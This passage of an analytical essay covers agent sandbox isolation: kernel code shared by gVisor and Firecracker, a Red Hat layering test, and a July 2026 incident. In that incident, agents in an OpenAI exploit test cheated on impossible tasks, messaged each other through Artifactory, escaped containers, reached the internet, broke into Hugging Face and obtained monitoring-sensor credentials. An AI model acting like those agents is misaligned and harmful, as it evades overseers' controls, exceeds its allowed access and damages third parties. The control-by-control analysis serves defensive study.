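The filters allow gVisor and Firecracker only a small fraction of the kernel's system calls, yet more host code ran under both than under native Linux. This is partly because a few calls can trigger a lot of code, and partly because virtual machines and containers need extra support from the kernel. Much of the additional code was extra branches in functions that native Linux also used.

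gVisor's handling of memory illustrates the difference between using code less often and not using it. gVisor requests memory from the host in large blocks and divides it up itself. The host function that assigns memory ran more than a million times under ordinary containers, but only 5,382 times under gVisor and 3,741 times under Firecracker. This reduces the load on the host, but gVisor still used largely the same lines of memory code as the containers did. A faulty line has to run only once to do harm.

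The study's counts imply that gVisor and Firecracker are not fully independent, since 82% to 85% of the host code that ran under Firecracker in each of the four workloads also ran under gVisor. gVisor has its own networking software, but about 93% of the host kernel's networking code that ran under it also ran under ordinary containers, because the host still has to check and forward the packets. Firecracker used the least networking code because the guest kernel does most of that work, but PwnEscape showed that the remaining host code can be enough for an escape.

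These percentages are not estimates of β, because an agent may have no way to influence much of the common code. Anjali and colleagues tested versions from 2019 and 2020, and cautioned that simple workloads give only a hint about security. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) found that Firecracker's filter now permits 55 system calls and gVisor's permits 84. Both filters are looser than in 2020 but far stricter than the container product tested in the same paper, which had no filter.

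An operator can also run gVisor inside a microVM, where it relies on the guest's kernel instead of the host's. An agent would have to defeat gVisor and then the microVM, though a Linux flaw present in both kernels might help it defeat both.

### Two sandboxes, alone and combined

Red Hat published a direct test of layering on 23 July 2026. It ran three copies of one coding agent on a Kubernetes cluster. The first ran in a Kata microVM. The second ran in OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, which restricts what programs can do and which addresses they can reach, but runs in an ordinary container. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

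Red Hat tried two attacks on each. In the first, a program sent the agent's secrets to another machine. The testers assumed that a malicious instruction had tricked the agent into doing this, and ran the program themselves so that the result would not depend on whether the model refused. The second attack used Copy Fail. Afterwards, the testers started a fresh container on the same host to see whether the damage had spread.

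| Attack | Kata alone | OpenShell alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to another machine | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail | Contained | Spread to another container | Contained |

Kata did not stop the leak because the program used the network connection that the microVM had given it. OpenShell failed against Copy Fail with all its protections on, because they all depend on the kernel working correctly. Red Hat warned that this type of flaw could even let an attacker alter the security software.

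This is useful evidence that the two products cover different dangers. Red Hat sells one of them, but it published its configuration and attack programs so that others can repeat the test. In every case, though, only one of the two layers could stop the attack, so the results do not show that combining them gives two independent chances to stop it. If OpenShell had let the secrets through, Kata would not have stopped them, and if Copy Fail had broken out of Kata, OpenShell would not have contained it. The chance that each attack would succeed was therefore the failure rate of one layer, not the product of two.

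Red Hat also did not test a multi-stage attack. In the combined arrangement, OpenShell's network guard shares the guest kernel with the agent. Copy Fail failed inside the microVM because of the way Kata supplies files, but an agent that exploited a different kernel flaw might take over the guest, disable the guard and send out the secrets without leaving the microVM. A network control outside the guest would close that gap.

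### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, control by control

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested a whole set of controls against agents that kept looking for a way past them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Some of the 898 tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

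OpenAI's environment blocked direct internet access, whereas the connection in Irregular's tests was open from the start. OpenAI's controls failed in different ways.

| Control | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Container around each agent | No agent is on record as leaving one in this test before 9 July | Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine beneath their containers on 9 July |
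| Outbound network rules | They refused one of those agents a direct connection | The agent went through the package service, Artifactory |
| Separation of agents from one another | Agents had no approved channel between their containers | Agents left messages for each other in Artifactory |
| Repairs to Artifactory on 5 and 6 July | Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed | Agents reached the internet on 8 July through a different flaw |
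| Security monitoring | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Tests continued after the first alert and resumed after the second |

The network rules were more effective than the outcome suggests. They worked even against an agent with full control of the machine beneath its container, as an independent layer should. But they did not cover Artifactory, which every agent could reach and which had its own outside connection.

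Artifactory also connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. It does not isolate its users' activity, so agents could see that others were using it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it leave messages. As early as 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

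Those totals come from two researchers at the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they lacked data on a small part of the activity. Their findings broadly agree with OpenAI's own account.

The messages between agents made the sandboxes' failures much more correlated. An agent working alone would have had to find every flaw and password itself. On 10 July, one agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others. It would be inaccurate to model such a system as several hundred sandboxes that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, because every agent can use what one agent finds.

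### Why the early alerts did not stop it

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet when it should not have. After the network-scanning alert of 27 June, staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, but let the test continue.

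The second alert came after heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. This time they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The next day they told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

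The repair was based on the assumption that the main problem was one flaw and one credential. The rebuilt server still had other unknown flaws, an outside connection and hundreds of agents looking for a way to use it. Some of those agents came from a model whose training had coincided with the earlier messages and internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the incident response did not yet see how significant the communication between agents was.

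Trust in the network boundary may have weakened several controls at once. The test asked agents to attack software, so attacks in the records could look like normal work, and staff who trusted the boundary had less reason to worry about them. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the decision of 27 June. If it is right, prevention, detection and response shared a cause of failure that would not appear in any diagram of the software.

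The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. That day agents also used a publicly known kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to escape a container that ran Artifactory and take over its host. From there they gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster and read stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the layer meant to detect it, so keeping them within reach of the cluster made monitoring less independent.

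### What held outside OpenAI

Hugging Face's internal defences also failed one after another. The agents first ran code on one of the machines that process customers' datasets. In less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters, largely by using credentials they found along the way. They then used credentials for the company's private network to get past the protections around its source code. In total, they ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

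Some limits held. One agent used a stolen credential to read information about a single machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and found the company's published software clean. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. This failure rate offers limited reassurance, because the agents could fail thousands of times and needed only a few successes.

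The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. The customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own isolation held despite the customer's configuration mistake, so the agents got no further into Modal's platform.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face's monitoring had the independence that OpenAI's controls lacked. It used separate systems and credentials, and was run by separate staff who had no reason to regard the activity as part of a test. But it protected Hugging Face's systems rather than the sandbox, and it caught the agents only after they had taken data.

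On 20 July OpenAI required every workload in the affected environment to run inside a microVM, at first without network access. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it. Removing Artifactory was the more important change for this incident, because the agents had reached the internet on 8 July, the day before the first recorded takeover of a machine beneath a container.

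## Whether AI bug-finding favours one stack or many

In 2003, when Geer and Aucsmith disagreed about monoculture, finding a serious flaw in an operating system usually took a skilled person weeks or months. AI models can now find one for a few thousand dollars or less. This weakens the case for diversity, because a second or third isolation stack is less of an obstacle to an attacker. It also weakens the case for a common stack, because a flaw that is now cheap to find still exposes everyone who uses that stack. Much depends on whether defenders search first and how quickly their fixes reach affected machines.

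### The head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before similar models became common. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners joined at launch, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

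This arrangement favoured widely used software. The launch partners included AWS, which develops Firecracker; Google, which develops gVisor; Microsoft, which develops Hyper-V; and the Linux Foundation. An operator that used their products could benefit from the search without taking part, whereas a company that had written its own sandbox would have had to obtain access and do the work itself. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* welcomed the programme as help for overstretched maintainers. Supporters of a common stack recommend this kind of pooled maintenance.

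Uncommon software can still be inexpensive to search for bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, which has far fewer users than Linux, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw. A similar search of FFmpeg, a very widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

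It is less clear how much of this was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building working attacks (plausible range three to 13 months), but the evidence on finding flaws was ambiguous. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun to spend far more on searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

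Epoch AI's main counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This lends support to a common stack, since it suggests that repeated searching can exhaust the flaws that current models can find. But curl is far smaller than Linux, so the same may not be true there.

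The head start was always going to be short. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believe they can keep these abilities from malicious users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. By October Anthropic had also opened its strongest models to qualified security professionals, which should help the maintainers of less common software catch up.

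### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

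Repairs came much more slowly. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had a fix. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 fixes for 1,596 reports across all severities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number odd and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says most reports were recent, some fixes appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The figures OpenAI had published for its own programme by August look somewhat better, with 858 issues found in 41 open-source projects and 143 fixes accepted by maintainers.

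Linux developers are fixing many more security flaws per release, which shows both progress and the size of the problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, has charted how many numbered flaws (CVEs) each release fixes. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), the average was about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2. The rise does not mean that Linux has become less secure, because these flaws have been fixed and many of them were old.

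Yet in November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw could let an ordinary program take full control of the kernel it runs on. In a container that can amount to an escape, but in a microVM it gives control only of the guest. The flaws are therefore a much stronger argument against relying on containers than against relying on Firecracker. They also suggest that a few months of searching is not enough to clean up the shared kernel.

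Hypervisors have held up better, though not completely. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. They did not name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. A hostile guest could probably have used it to crash the host, but the model failed to build a working escape. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that in August an OpenAI model with restricted access escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, by the tester's count, but did not escape Firecracker. Two months later, PwnEscape showed that Firecracker still depends on the Linux host beneath it.

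*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a container benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute. It reports that Mythos Preview, released within two months of the benchmark, solved every task at least once. However, the tasks used known flaws inserted on purpose and left out hypervisors.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

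Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost of OpenAI's run at roughly $1,280 per flaw. An attacker needs only one flaw or a short series of them, but it has to lead all the way out of the sandbox, so an escape probably costs more than that average.

Suppose ten operators together have $1.2 million to search for flaws, and a way out of an unsearched stack costs an attacker $20,000. If the operators spend all their money on one stack and fix everything they find, the attacker's cost rises to $200,000. If they split the money evenly across ten stacks, spending $120,000 on each, it rises only to $40,000. The $1.2 million is what OpenAI spent on Linux, and the other figures are invented.

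| | One shared stack | Ten separate stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' spending on each stack | $1.2 million | $120,000 |
| Attacker's cost to breach one operator | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Attacker's cost to breach all ten | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Sharing a stack makes the first breach five times as expensive, while using separate stacks doubles the cost of breaching all ten. This tradeoff is familiar, but cheap bug-finding has made the benefit of separate stacks small in absolute terms. If each way out had cost $1 million in experts' time, ten stacks would have added $9 million to the cost of breaching everyone. In the table they add $200,000, which a well-organised criminal group could afford.

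The result changes if the operators find flaws but do not fix them, because the attacker's cost then stays near $20,000 per stack. Breaching one operator costs the same under either arrangement, but breaching all ten costs $20,000 on the shared stack and $200,000 on separate ones. The shared stack's advantage comes entirely from repairs, so the record of 75 fixes for 530 reports seriously weakens the case for sharing.

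AI also reduces the work of building alternatives. Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the uses of models like Mythos Preview, and the 48 AI-written versions of the anti-missile program showed that a second implementation can be written without another team. But someone still has to search the new program for flaws and maintain it. Keeping its source code private would offer limited protection, because according to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview can also find flaws in programs without their source code. A stack that one company wrote with AI last month has had no outside scrutiny, so an attacker's model could find flaws in it that nobody else has looked for.

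Supporters of independent layers have less reason to change their minds, because some layers work even when software has unknown flaws. An agent cannot steal useful credentials if none are within its reach, however good it is at finding flaws, and if staff stop it after an hour, it has only an hour to look for flaws. Anthropic similarly recommends measures such as secure default settings and thorough logging because they help even when a particular patch is late. Cheap discovery does lower the value of a second software layer, just as it lowers the value of a second product. If finding a way through each of two layers costs $40,000, getting through both costs about $80,000.

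### Why kernel fixes arrive late

A Linux fix normally starts with the kernel's developers, who accept it into the main version and copy it to the older versions they still support. A distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu then builds and tests a package, and the operator installs it and usually restarts the host. The patch gap runs from when the fix becomes public until the last host is restarted.

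Attackers can now exploit that interval quickly. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public information about kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, and in one case it produced a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. They write that this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. They ask distributors to ship fixes sooner and, where possible, to let users install them without a restart.

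Distributions have started to respond. Fagioli (2026), in *AI is finding so many Linux bugs*, reported in September that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was changing its kernel releases to deliver fixes sooner. The new cycle is two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Unless the distributor treats it as urgent, a fix that becomes ready at a random point in the cycle waits a week on average, which is still several times longer than the model needed.

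Operators also take time to install patches. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was already public. SecurityWeek reported that CISA later recommended that organisations patch it by 30 August, so an operator that patched on that date would have been exposed for six weeks after the agents' attack. Restarting a host to apply a patch interrupts every sandbox on it. But agent sandboxes often last only minutes or hours, so an operator can stop placing new ones on a host, let the existing ones finish and then restart it. This is harder for a company with long training runs.

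Sometimes a flaw becomes public before the fixes are ready. The researcher who reported Dirty Frag had agreed to keep it secret until 12 May while distributions prepared fixes. On 7 May an unrelated party broke the secrecy, and the details became public without a full set of patches, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. As more people run similar models on the same kernel, they will presumably find the same flaws more often. This makes secrecy less reliable, but it also makes a defender's fix more likely to remove a flaw that some attacker would have found.

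### Fixes without a security label

Distributions that promise stability keep one kernel version for years and copy selected fixes into it (backporting). They prioritise fixes marked as relevant to security. If a developer fixes a bug without realising it was dangerous, they won't mark the fix, so it may not reach users until the next major version.

Trail of Bits found an example on a machine running Debian 12, an older version that still gets security updates. The main Linux kernel already had a fix for a flaw in KVM, but Debian 12's kernel did not, because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem. The tester concluded that backporting was "simply too long" and that operators now need a distribution with rapid updates. This is one tester's experience on one machine, but the same gap can arise in any distribution that relies on security labels to choose which fixes to backport.

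Missing labels are fairly common outside the kernel too. Of the 75 fixes that Anthropic counted in May, 10 came without a public security notice, and Anthropic had to use Claude to look for those. An attacker can do the same, since every change to an open-source program is public. Leaving off the label used to give some protection against attackers who did not read the code closely, but now that models can read every change, it mostly delays defenders.

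The kernel's developers go to the other extreme and deliberately give CVE numbers to flaws whose importance is uncertain. *Debian's 1,313-CVE Kernel Update* (Hermes, 2026) describes the result, a single Debian update of 29 September that fixed 1,313 CVEs. No operator can assess that many one by one. AI may help. Openwall (2026) published a review of recent kernel flaws in which a series of Claude models sorted the flaws by seriousness and cheaply dismissed most of the easy cases. The simplest policy is to install the whole update without selecting individual fixes, but then a faulty update also reaches every machine quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. Staged release reduces that danger but lengthens the patch gap for the hosts that wait.

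### Whether a uniform or a mixed fleet is repaired sooner

Whether AI bug-finding favours one stack or many depends on what the fleet mixes, and the worst kind of variety is several distributions of one kernel. Suppose a Linux fix becomes public today, and three distributions deliver it after two, six and 16 days. A company that runs a third of its hosts on each waits eight days on average, and its last hosts wait 16. The mix gives it no protection in return, because all three distributions contain the flaw, and attackers can learn from the first distribution's fix what to look for on the others. A company that runs only the fastest distribution finishes its downloads on the second day.

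A flaw in KVM affects only part of a fleet that mixes KVM with Hyper-V. A uniform fleet on a fast distribution will probably be repaired sooner for any one flaw, because the staff test one update and already know how to install it. A mixed fleet may take longer, but its most sensitive agents can move to the unaffected hosts in the meantime.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. The nearest comparison, from Anthropic's May figures, is between companies fixing their own code and maintainers fixing open-source code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks, while volunteers and other open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. The two groups of flaws differ in severity, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible: a company can change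 its own code at once, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer's time and an agreed disclosure date. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed". An operator that wants the shared stack repaired sooner may get more from paying for those maintainers' time than from adding a second stack of its own.
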